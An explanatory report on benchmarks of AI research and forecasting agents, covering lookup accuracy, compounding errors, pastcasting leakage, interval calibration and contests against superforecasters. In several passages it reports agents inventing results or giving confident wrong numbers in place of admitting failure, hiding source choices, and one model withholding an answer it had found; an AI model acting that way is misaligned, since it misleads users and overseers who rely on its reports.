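The paper's best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, scored 0.51 on the live web. Agents using two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.49 and 0.48, and one using GPT-4 Turbo, a model from April 2024, scored 0.27. With only 89 tasks and two attempts at each, differences of a few hundredths mean little.

Bosse and colleagues compare these scores with a ceiling of about 0.8, their "rough sense" of what a perfect agent would score, given that some answers are subjective and the answer key and grading may contain errors. They say a smart generalist with ample time would reach this ceiling, but nobody tested that by giving the tasks to a fresh group of researchers.

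Their estimate of progress also depends on the guess that the ceiling is 0.8. Agents' scores rose from 0.27 with GPT-4 Turbo to 0.51 with o3, which closed 45% of the gap between 0.27 and that ceiling. The figure would be 56% with a ceiling of 0.7 and 38% with a ceiling of 0.9.

Allowing people "ample time" also makes the comparison uneven, because the agents typically worked for one to ten minutes, while some of the list-making tasks can take a person hours or even days. A fairer comparison might give people the same few minutes or let the agents run much longer. Bosse and colleagues had the impression that agents could already do many tasks that take someone unfamiliar with the task about 20 minutes, though not reliably, and only if the task needed little planning and had few plausible wrong answers.

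The agents might also have done better with more help. Their prompts were only a few sentences long and didn't emphasize thoroughness. On the 66 tasks that didn't require blocked pages, o3 in ChatGPT scored higher than o3 in the researchers' own agent, perhaps because ChatGPT more often checked its answers before finishing. o3 in ChatGPT also scored higher than OpenAI's Deep Research, a slower product made for long research tasks. These comparisons use one attempt per task for each commercial product.

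### The leaderboard in 2026

FutureSearch has since expanded the test to 169 tasks and changed some of the original ones. Its latest leaderboard is from 10 June 2026. These are some of the scores, with the reasoning effort in brackets:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 0.553 | $0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 0.540 | $0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (low) | 0.514 | $0.24 |
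| Claude Opus 4.8 (high) | 0.502 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (low) | 0.498 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 0.496 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.481 | $0.39 |
| o3 | 0.452 | $0.12 |

The best score is 0.10 above o3's, a modest gain for a year of rapid progress in AI. Some newer models did worse than older ones. For example, Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.6 at every effort level reported for both. More reasoning effort improved Opus 4.6's score but not GPT-5's.

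The gains may be slow because models have improved less at open-ended research than at mathematics or programming, or because the simple agent loop holds back newer models. The true ceiling may also be below 0.8, in which case newer models are closer to it than they seem. FutureSearch hasn't published a measured human score for the enlarged test, so we can't tell from the leaderboard which explanation is right.

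The research ranking also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which FutureSearch has tested on forecasting. Epoch AI's *DeepResearchBench* page takes its scores from FutureSearch, so it is not an independent check. FutureSearch has a commercial interest in research agents, although a grant from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported the original paper.

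### How errors compound

The 59% chance of getting five lookups right, when each succeeds 90% of the time, changes sharply with the success rate and the number of lookups. The table again assumes that failures are independent:

| Success rate of each lookup | 2 lookups | 3 lookups | 5 lookups | 10 lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
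| 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

A plan that needs fewer numbers, as Bosse and colleagues recommend, can therefore be much more likely to succeed. If each lookup has a 90% chance of success, cutting the number of lookups from five to two raises the chance that all of them succeed from 59% to 81%. Keeping all five but halving each one's failure rate raises it to 77%.

Real failures are often not independent. If all five inputs come from one company report and the agent opens the wrong year's edition, it gets all five wrong. When errors fall in the same answers, more of the other answers are fully correct, so the overall success rate can be anywhere from 59% to 90%. But the table also assumes that the agent always picks the right formula. If it does so only 90% of the time, the 59% falls to 53%.

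The calculation also assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong, which suits an exact answer better than an estimate. If a total has five equal parts and one of them is 10% too high, the total is only 2% too high. If one factor in a product is 10% too high, the product is also 10% too high.

### Looking up company figures

Daloopa, a company that sells a database of financial figures, used a test called FinRetrieval to measure how accurately agents look up single figures, such as how many trucks Volvo delivered in Asia in a particular quarter. It gave 500 questions to agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. With web search alone, their accuracy ranged from 20% to 71%. When they could also use Daloopa's database, all three scored 89–91%.

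An agent that gets 71% of lookups right would get five independent figures all right 18% of the time. An agent with 90.8% accuracy, the best result with the database, would do so 62% of the time. The test favors Daloopa's product because the company chose only questions whose answers were in its database. Web search would probably compare better on questions chosen from elsewhere.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the right data available in the database but still got 46 answers wrong, and 63% of these errors came from confusing financial periods. Daloopa labels a financial year by the year in which it starts, so the year to March 2023 is "2022". The agent asked for 2023 and got the wrong year's figure. Accuracy was about 96% for foreign companies whose year ends in December, but 65% for those whose year ends in March.

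Another 20% of the errors came from choosing a similar series, such as gross production instead of net production, and about 7% came from faults in the data. If clearer labels removed every period error, accuracy would rise from 90.8% to about 96.6%.

DeepWeb-Bench, by Xie and colleagues, has 100 much harder tasks, each a table of 64 figures about companies or similar subjects. The best of nine models, GPT-5.5, scored 33.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 31.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 37.8% on figures it only had to retrieve and 32.6% on those it had to derive. This gap is smaller than compounding errors would suggest because answers can earn partial marks. For example, GPT-5.5 earned half marks for a figure for BYD's profit per car that was 29% too high.

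These low scores partly reflect the time limit. An agent had 30 minutes for a whole table, or about 28 seconds per figure, and got no credit for blank cells. Average scores by subject ranged from 15% for American mortgage investment trusts to 83% for luxury goods companies, whose filings are plentiful and consistent. GPT-5.5 graded the answers and also came first, though its grades agreed well with human ones on a sample of 200 figures. Xie and colleagues don't report human scores for comparison.

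### People and agents on the same questions

On BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of 1,266 questions, people solved 29.2% and gave up on the rest, with a limit of two hours, according to a summary titled *Benchmarking Browsing Agents*. The low human score is partly by design, because the questions had already been checked to make sure people couldn't solve them within ten minutes. OpenAI also checked that its own models of the time couldn't solve them.

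The best models now solve about three times as many of these tasks as people did. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement listed scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, the highest score in Steel.dev's main ranking was 92.2%, for a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs four agents in parallel. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was at 91.2%.

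Most of these scores come from the models' own developers, but outside testing offers some support. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, got 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 in its own run, with a 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3%.

These scores overstate how much better the models are than people at research. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% with a setup that allowed up to 10 million tokens, or several million words, which no person could read in two hours. Models may also remember some of the answers. GPT-5.4 scored 82.7% on BrowseComp, but was only about 12 points ahead of people on LiveBrowseComp, which uses fresh questions.

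People did even worse on *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a similar test about Korean subjects. Native Korean speakers, working with limited time, could use any ordinary search engine but no AI assistant. They answered 9 of 60 questions correctly (15%), while GPT-5.5 answered 26 (43%). People did better on the 30 synthetic questions (eight correct) than on the 30 from the main, verified set (one correct), perhaps because the researchers had tuned the synthetic set to make models fail. The sample is small, but a gap of 17 questions out of 60 is unlikely to be due to chance.

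Agents and human researchers perform more similarly when they search the same limited collection of documents. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a set of 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDF documents. One question asks for Minnesota's total excess revenue from building permits between 2014 and 2019. No single report covers the whole period, so the agent has to find two reports and add up the right figures.

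The best agents were about as accurate as people on MADQA but searched much less efficiently. They compensated for weak planning with brute-force searching, and sometimes repeated searches that had turned up nothing. Their accuracy was also nearly 20% below what was possible when given the right pages. People and agents tended to succeed on different questions, so a person checking an agent's answers may catch many of its mistakes. The study's main comparison didn't test this.

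None of these tests timed researchers and agents on the same open-ended estimate, such as the number of Chinese people above an income level. They show that current agents beat time-limited people at finding obscure facts, and that agents could match people at answering questions from documents by early 2026. The main comparison of the judgement needed for a good estimate is still Bosse and colleagues' 2025 impression of models now far behind the best.

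### What goes wrong in the agents' logs

Bosse and colleagues read many of their agents' logs, which record each search, page and decision. The agents often accepted the first thing that seemed like an answer. When asked for the best result any system had achieved with a certain technology, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran a few searches, found a leaderboard and reported the top number, which was wrong. A careful researcher would have checked whether the leaderboard was up to date and looked for better results elsewhere.

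Agents also accepted poor sources too readily. In one task that asked for the highest-quality figure, o3 used a poor version of the statistic even though the second result of its search was a much better source. Bosse and colleagues estimate that accepting a wrong solution as correct caused perhaps 5–10% of the best models' failures.

Some agents found better methods as they worked. One task required adding up figures spread over many pages. GPT-4 Turbo found one of the figures and reported it as the total. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed a pattern in the URLs and went through the pages one by one.

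To count failures, the researchers had o3 check the individual steps of 16 to 32 logs for each of six models. They kept only three kinds of failure that it could identify reliably:

| Model | Invented information | Repeated an action | Forgot information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.9% of steps | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.4% | 23.6% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.9% | 4.4% | 11.5% |

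Forgetting was the best predictor of a low score, but the three failures together explained only about a tenth of the variation in scores. The rest probably came from choices that are harder to classify. Longer runs didn't generally score higher.

The way an agent divides its work can cause other errors. Mühlbacher and colleagues found that agents with an explicit plan sometimes failed to update it, got stuck, and then invented a result. Agents that delegated work often gave unclear instructions. A typical instruction was to fit a curve to "quintile data", without saying which country's data to use or what the result was for. O1-preview did better because it specified the data, the calculation and the purpose.

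Failures of scope and source choice were still common on DeepWeb-Bench in 2026. Xie and colleagues attribute 15% of the four best models' failed answers to drifting from the scope of the question, and 18% to choosing a source without mentioning the choice. A user who sees only the final number cannot spot either problem.

### Wrong numbers and admissions

An agent that fails to find a number can still be useful if it reports the failure. In the Find Number tasks of Deep Research Bench, 70–80% of failures seemed to be wrong answers rather than refusals. This estimate, made "from eyeballing results and traces", comes from a reply to a reader's question on the forum LessWrong, where FutureSearch (2025) had described the benchmark.

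Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. In 30 of its 40 failures, or three quarters, it gives a wrong number, and in the other 10 it reports that it failed. A third of the 90 numbers the user receives are then wrong. If the agent had reported all 40 failures, every number it gave would have been right, and its score would still have been 60%.

Stronger models seem less likely to invent an answer. In DeepWeb-Bench, Xie and colleagues found that false precision, meaning an exact number where the evidence supported only a range or no answer, made up 22% of failed answers for the four strongest models and 38% for the other five. The stronger models also failed less often, so the difference per question was probably larger.

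In Daloopa's test, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 was too reluctant to answer. With web search alone, it got only 20% of the questions right, mainly because its search tool returned short extracts and couldn't open full pages. But in 55% of its failures, it had found a plausible answer and declined to give it. If all of those answers had been right, its score would have been 64%. When asked for a forecast of the metals company Alcoa's maintenance costs, it found the correct figure of $10 million in a search result, ran five more searches to confirm it, and then reported that it couldn't find the amount.

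## Forecasting numbers from archived news

Researchers can't score a forecast of next year's copper output until next year. To avoid the wait, they use pastcasting, in which an agent forecasts an event that has already happened, using only information from before the event. Because the outcome is on record, they can score the forecast immediately and put the same questions to each new model.

Forecasting tests need many questions because a single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast. Suppose each event has a true probability of 70%. An agent that always says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one that always says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. On each question, the 70% forecast scores better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't, so it takes about 340 independent questions before the expected gap of 0.01 is twice its standard error. Pastcasting makes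 it practical to ask that many. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan et al., 2026) collected 24,300 forecasts by asking 27 combinations of model and settings the same 300 questions three times each. Nobody could rerun a live test this way, because the news would have changed.

### How later information gets in

The main weakness of pastcasting is leakage. The model may already know the outcome from its training, so Ma and colleagues allow a question for a given model only if

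training cutoff ≤ forecast date < date of the outcome

The cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends according to its developer, is unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November, though this may have been a guess, since the press had discussed a November visit in October. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

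Instructing a model to ignore information from after the forecast date doesn't solve the problem of leakage, because models can't reliably identify which information is too recent. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) checked the individual claims behind 2,769 forecasts and found substantial leakage under ordinary prompting.

Later information also gets in through web pages that have changed since publication. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, describe a November 2021 question on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. A Google search limited to pages from before the question date returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. For another question, a page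 marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the outcome. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answers the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

Search rankings leak information in a subtler way. Today's search engines rank old pages using current knowledge, so the selection of results hints at what happened later, even if every page is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it only became world-famous after the Covid-19 pandemic began.

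The choice of questions can also reveal answers. For example, a test might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An agent that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because the researchers already have an answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 test by Halawi and colleagues had this flaw.

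Questions written from news reports after the event also favor outcomes that made the news. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. Numerical tests built this way contain too few collapses. If a company closes early in the year, its third-quarter revenue is zero, but the press stops writing about it, so the question never enters the test.

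### How much leakage there is

El Lahib and colleagues measured how often date-restricted searches returned information from after the cutoff, using about 390 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and roughly 100 pages per question. Google returned at least one page with strong evidence from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions, and at least one page that stated the answer outright for 41%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. The problem was worse for older questions, with later information in about 46% of Google's pages for questions from 2021 and 2022, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

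To measure the effect on scores, they had the model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 using different sets of pages:

| Pages supplied | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong later evidence or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

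Leakage made a forecaster that was barely better than always answering 50% look excellent. The experiment exaggerates the usual effect, though, because all 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer, and the model received the leaked pages without the clean ones that would normally accompany them. The score of 0.129 is also surprisingly poor for a model that had been given the answers. Some of those answers may have been wrong or unclear, because the same model had judged which pages contained them, and it agreed with human judgements of how severe the leakage was on only 76% of a sample.

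Stronger filters remove most leaked pages. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, added a second model that read each search result and discarded anything from after the forecast date. Murphy also blocked pages likely to show the outcome and limited the agent's data tools to earlier dates. A third model then checked 2,272 search results. According to that check, the filter had caught 320 of 341 leaks, and only 1.5% of the results that reached the agent contained later information. In OracleProto, which filters results similarly, the figure was 1.37%.

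These rates are for single results, and an agent reads many results per question. Murphy's agent saw at least one leaked result on 14 (18%) of the 76 questions for which it searched the web. Ma and colleagues allowed up to 20 results per question. If each result independently had a 1.37% chance of containing a leak, about 24% of questions with 20 results would have at least one. Neither study measured how much leaked results changed the forecasts.

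Murphy's filter also discarded 577 clean results, 30% of the total, which leaves an agent with less evidence to forecast from. Paleka and colleagues point out that filtering can also make an agent look better than it is. Dropping an updated page removes its original text too, and that text may have pointed towards the wrong outcome.

A frozen copy of the web, like the one Bosse and colleagues made for Deep Research Bench, keeps out later edits. It doesn't fully solve the problem of search rankings if the system still starts with a live Google search. A closed archive with its own search tool avoids both problems if its documents are dated correctly.

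### QuantSightBench

Qin and Andriushchenko published QuantSightBench in April 2026 with 1,000 numerical questions that they had generated from news articles. About a quarter of the questions concern business, finance and technology, and the rest range from politics to sport. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. Agents have a closed archive of about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025, from outlets such as CNN, Forbes and the *Hindustan Times*. They can search it as often as they like, and each search returns up to five articles.

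The agents had to give 90% ranges, and none of the 11 models came close to 90% coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko give exact figures for eight of them:

| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges, with search |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

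Chance typically moves each figure by a little over one percentage point. It can't explain a shortfall of 11 points or more, but it could easily change the order of models ranked next to each other.

The shortfall may be larger, because some of the questions aren't forecasts. One sample question asks how many deaths in the crash of Air India Flight 171 had been confirmed by October 2025. The crash was in June, and the final toll of 260 was public well before the archive ends, so an agent only had to find it. The question on climate finance has the same flaw. If such questions are common, coverage on the genuine forecasts must be lower than the table shows.

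Coverage also fell when the prompt asked for a range without naming a confidence level, from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Naming 90% in the prompt is therefore an easy way to improve coverage, though both models still fell short of 90%.

### What background and search add

Qin and Andriushchenko tested the models in three settings. In the first, the model received only the question. In the second, it also received some background, and in the third, it could search the archive as well.

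Background generally improved both coverage and interval scores. Search improved them further overall, mostly for weaker models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. The leading models gained less, and for some of them search didn't improve coverage at all. GPT-5.1's ranges contained the answer 74.6% of the time with search and 76–78% of the time with background alone, depending on its reasoning effort. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 68.0% and 70–73%. These differences are small, and narrower ranges may have made up for them.

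The researchers suggest that the leading models already get much of what they need from the background, but this seems doubtful because the sample backgrounds contain very little. The one for the silver question states only that deficits arise when demand exceeds supply and that they affect prices and availability. More likely, the leading models learned more recent figures in training, and the information they still lack is about the future, which no archived article could supply.

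More reasoning helped some models in the background setting. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. In the memory tests by Hobor and colleagues, by contrast, extra reasoning effort didn't significantly improve coverage.

### Very large numbers

Coverage falls as the numbers get larger. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, coverage was below 65% for most models and below 50% for several.

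Qin and Andriushchenko attribute the fall to a poor sense of scale, but they don't test the cause. Part of the explanation is probably that small numbers are often counts with few plausible values, so a range of 2 to 6 covers many of them, while large numbers are more often the product of several uncertain factors, whose errors multiply. Models may also confuse units. If an agent answers in thousands when the question is in single units, its whole range is off by a factor of 1,000. In an interval score on natural logarithms, that adds a penalty of about 138 (20 × ln 1,000), so one such error in every 20 questions would worsen the average by about 7. Gemini 3 Pro's average score for the largest numbers was 23.7, and a few such errors could account for much of it.

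Part of the fall in coverage may come from sorting the questions by their answers. Suppose a quantity could turn out to be anything from 50,000 to 150,000. It counts as very large only if it comes out high, which is also when it is most likely to exceed the upper bound of the forecast range. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore tend to have lower coverage among the largest outcomes. Sorting by the models' own estimates would avoid this effect.

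### More searches, lower coverage

Across all the models, coverage was about 86% for forecasts made after one round of searching and 65% for those made after five. The agents decided for themselves when to stop and presumably searched longer on hard questions, so this difference doesn't show that searching harms forecasts.

Suppose easy questions take one round of searching and hard ones take five, and searching raises coverage on the hard questions from 55% to 65%. The results would look as they do even though search helped. Qin and Andriushchenko also think difficulty is the likely cause. To measure the effect of additional searches, researchers would have to stop agents after a randomly chosen number of rounds and compare forecasts for the same questions.

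### Lower coverage with a better interval score

Claude Opus 4.6's ranges contained the answer slightly less often than GPT-5.4's (73.6% versus 75.3%), but its interval score was better (7.00 versus 7.32, where lower is better). The two measures can rank the models differently because coverage is only the share of ranges that contain the answer, while the interval score also depends on how wide the ranges are and how far outside them the answer falls.

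At the 90% level,

average score = average width + 20 × share of misses × average size of a miss

Qin and Andriushchenko don't give the widths. Suppose both models' ranges had an average width of 1 in natural logarithms, which makes the upper bound typically 2.7 times the lower. The rest of the score then comes from misses:

- GPT-5.4 missed 24.7% of the time, so its average miss was 6.32 ÷ (20 × 0.247) = 1.28, a factor of 3.6.
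- Claude Opus 4.6 missed 26.4% of the time, so its average miss was 6.00 ÷ (20 × 0.264) = 1.14, a factor of 3.1.

On this assumption, Claude Opus 4.6's ranges missed slightly more often, but by less. Its advantage could also have come from narrower ranges. For someone planning a budget, a range that falls slightly short is usually less harmful than one that is wrong by a factor of four, so the model with lower coverage may well be more useful.

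Both scores are poor. A range whose upper bound is about 1,100 times its lower bound would also score 7 if it always contained the answer. The scoring rule penalizes large misses heavily, so a few questions may account for much of the average.

### Bench to the Future 2

FutureSearch has built a series of pastcasting tests on frozen web pages. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, describe the second, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025 with about 10,000 saved pages each. All the questions are yes-or-no, so the test provides no evidence on numerical ranges. Its main contribution is to separate research from judgement. In one experiment, the models did their own research. In the other, they all received the same research summaries and couldn't search:

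| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, shared summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Claude Opus 4.6 led only when it did its own research, so its advantage seems to come more from finding evidence than from weighing it. A forecaster that always gave the overall share of "yes" answers as its probability would have scored about 0.20.

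Expert forecasters examined 130 of Claude Opus 4.6's worst forecasts and found serious errors of reasoning in only 24. Several of these errors came from taking public figures at their word. For example, the agent gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university staff would declare a nationwide strike of at least a week, mainly because the union's president had said of the next stage that there would be "no going back". At the same press conference, the union had said it would meet later to decide on a longer strike. It suspended its action after nine days and eventually signed an agreement with the government.

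FutureSearch's own agent scored 0.119, better than any single model. It combines several runs and corrects its probabilities using past results. It costs $1.68 per question, compared with $0.55 for Claude Opus 4.6. The company used the test to develop the agent, so the score may somewhat overstate its accuracy. A simple average of four agents' forecasts scored 0.125.

AI agents both wrote and resolved the questions, and some of their answers are wrong. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert checked 100 of the original 1,499 questions. The agents had answered two incorrectly and had answered two others that had no valid answer. If 2% of answers are wrong and forecasters usually give the true outcome a high probability, the errors could add 0.01 or more to their Brier scores, which is about the gap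 between first and second place. The errors matter less for the ranking because they affect every forecaster. Liptay and colleagues also removed some doubtful questions before running their test.

### Bench to the Future 3

The third edition includes numerical questions. FutureSearch's *Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3)* has 2,386 questions from late April and May 2026, of which 371 are numerical. The table gives the results from June to August, as Brier scores for the yes-or-no questions and ranked probability scores for the numerical ones. Lower is better for both:

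| Agent (reasoning effort) | Yes-or-no questions | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's own agent | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 5 (very high) | 0.116 | 0.128 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 0.137 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (very high) | 0.130 | 0.135 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (very high) | 0.139 | 0.146 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (very high) | 0.136 | 0.150 |
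| GLM-5.3 | 0.147 | 0.152 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.146 | 0.155 |

The scores in the two columns can't be compared because the questions differ and FutureSearch rescales the numerical scores. The rankings can be compared, and they differ. GPT-6 Astra was well behind Claude Opus 5 on yes-or-no questions but almost level with it on numbers, even though Astra ran at low effort. The 95% margins on the numerical scores are about ±0.01, so the first few places in that column are uncertain.

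FutureSearch built the test and also sells the top-ranked agent. That agent combines several runs, including some by Claude Opus 5, and leads Claude Opus 5 alone by only about 0.005. Others should in principle be able to check the ranking using the questions and saved pages. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page is not an independent check, because it takes its scores from FutureSearch. The page describes a version of the test with 1,907 questions, 392 of them numerical, which shows that the test has changed, so scores from different dates may not be comparable.

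Leakage is a particular concern for Claude Opus 5, whose training data runs to May 2026. FutureSearch asked it about five events from that month, including the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and it got none right. Its advantage over other models was no larger on questions closest to its cutoff, and it didn't give an unusual number of near-certain forecasts. These checks make it unlikely that the model had memorized many outcomes. FutureSearch acknowledges that the model may still have searched more effectively because its training data included more of that spring's news. The test also relies on live Google rankings to choose which saved pages an agent sees.

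### Better ranges or better guesses?

A model's ranges can improve because its central guesses get closer to the truth or because it gets better at judging how far off they are. Coverage alone doesn't show which happened. If errors are bell-shaped, cutting the typical error by a quarter would raise coverage from 65% to 79% even if the ranges stayed the same width.

Newer models generally give better ranges. Qin and Andriushchenko found higher coverage in newer generations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Gemini 3 Pro's ranges contained the answer 63–65% of the time with background information, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's did so 79.1% of the time with search. Those conditions differ, but search usually added little for leading models. But GPT-5.4's coverage was less than a percentage point above GPT-5.1's, and its interval score was clearly worse.

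On the numerical questions in Bench to the Future 3, Claude Opus 5 scored 5% better than Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3% better than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show modest progress in numerical forecasts up to the summer of 2026. They don't show whether the models have become better at judging how far off their guesses might be, because the ranked probability score rewards both accurate guesses and ranges of a suitable width, and FutureSearch publishes a calibration chart only for the yes-or-no questions.

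QuantSightBench offers some evidence that models can partly judge how far off their estimates are. All 11 models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off. However, Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width and the error by the true value, which creates some of this relationship because both ratios are large when the true value is tiny compared with the estimate.

Poor calibration seems to be a much smaller problem for probabilities. Liptay and colleagues split the Brier score into parts:

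Brier score = variation in the outcomes + calibration error − refinement

Refinement is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the sum is 0.199 + 0.005 − 0.073 = 0.131. No model's calibration error was above 0.012, so perfect calibration would have improved their scores only slightly. Grok 4.20 Beta had the lowest calibration error but the worst overall score, because its forecasts distinguished least between likely and unlikely events. Calibration is still a large problem for numerical ranges. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges would have to be about 30% wider to reach 90% coverage if its errors were normally distributed, and wider still if it sometimes makes very large errors.

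### Updating forecasts as news arrives

Most pastcasting tests require only one forecast per question, but people who rely on forecasts usually want them kept up to date. Ye and colleagues built Forecast-Dojo, published in September 2026, to test how well agents update their forecasts. Agents forecast events from Polymarket, usually on three to ten dates per event, and can search an archive of 18.8 million articles. All the questions have two or more fixed options, and none requires a numerical range.

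The agents' forecasts improved as news arrived, but the market's improved much faster. Between the first and last thirds of the forecast dates, the market's average Brier score fell from 0.597 to 0.438, and its lead over the agents more than doubled, from 0.073 to 0.168. The agents may have missed relevant news or given it too little weight. Traders could also draw on information that wasn't in the archive.

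Ye and colleagues gave the agents a notebook to carry their assessment, evidence and open questions from one date to the next. Forecasts improved for six models and got worse for the other six. The notebook saved money because agents no longer had to repeat their research. GPT-5.5's cost per forecast fell from $5.85 to $3.90, with no clear change in accuracy.

Training a small model, Qwen3-30B, on a larger model's research into questions about past events improved its Brier score on new events from 0.924 to 0.749. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771, so the model went from worse than an uninformed guess to slightly better.

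The best agent in the main test was GPT-5.6 Sol with the notebook, which scored 0.546. The market did better, at 0.498. Its lead is more impressive than it looks, because Ye and colleagues had removed some of its easiest successes, events for which it already put the probability of the right outcome near 100%.

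## Live forecasting tournaments against skilled humans

In a live tournament, agents forecast events that haven't happened yet, so the outcomes can't leak to them. People can also answer the same questions at the same time. But questions take time to resolve and skilled people are expensive, so most comparisons with them use about a hundred questions or fewer.

Two organisations run the main contests. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for their outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus, a forecasting site, sets bots against a team of its best human forecasters. In 2026, both found that the best AI systems had become about as accurate as these human forecasters.

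### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, the institute sets 500 yes-or-no questions, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future* (2025). A program writes half of them, the dataset questions, from templates and regularly updated data such as economic series, share prices and counts of riots. One asked whether a measure of expected inflation from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland would be higher a year later. The other half, the market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

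Entrants to the main leaderboard can search the web, combine several models or train their own. For market questions, the institute also gives them the market's price, in effect the crowd's probability, as of ten days before forecasts are due.

Because entrants join at different times and answer different questions, the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. On market questions, the market itself sets the standard:

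adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 market questions with known outcomes. The market scored 0.1003 on the same questions, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173, where a negative score means that the forecaster beat the market.

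Dataset questions have no market price. The institute estimates their difficulty from everyone's scores at once, by treating each score as a sum:

score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + gⱼ + chance

Here aᵢ depends only on the forecaster and gⱼ only on the question, so we can compare forecasters who never answered the same question. Suppose the superforecasters beat model A by 0.03 on questions from 2024, model B beats A by 0.02 on questions from 2025, and model C beats B by 0.02 on questions from 2026. C then comes out 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters. But if each of the three comparisons is typically off by 0.01, that estimate is typically off by 0.017 (0.01 × √3), which is more than C's lead.

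### From a clear human lead to likely parity

The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. In the initial ranking, the superforecasters came first, the median forecast from members of the public came second, and every model ranked below both.

By October 2025, the public had dropped to 22nd. The best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25). Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and projected that they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

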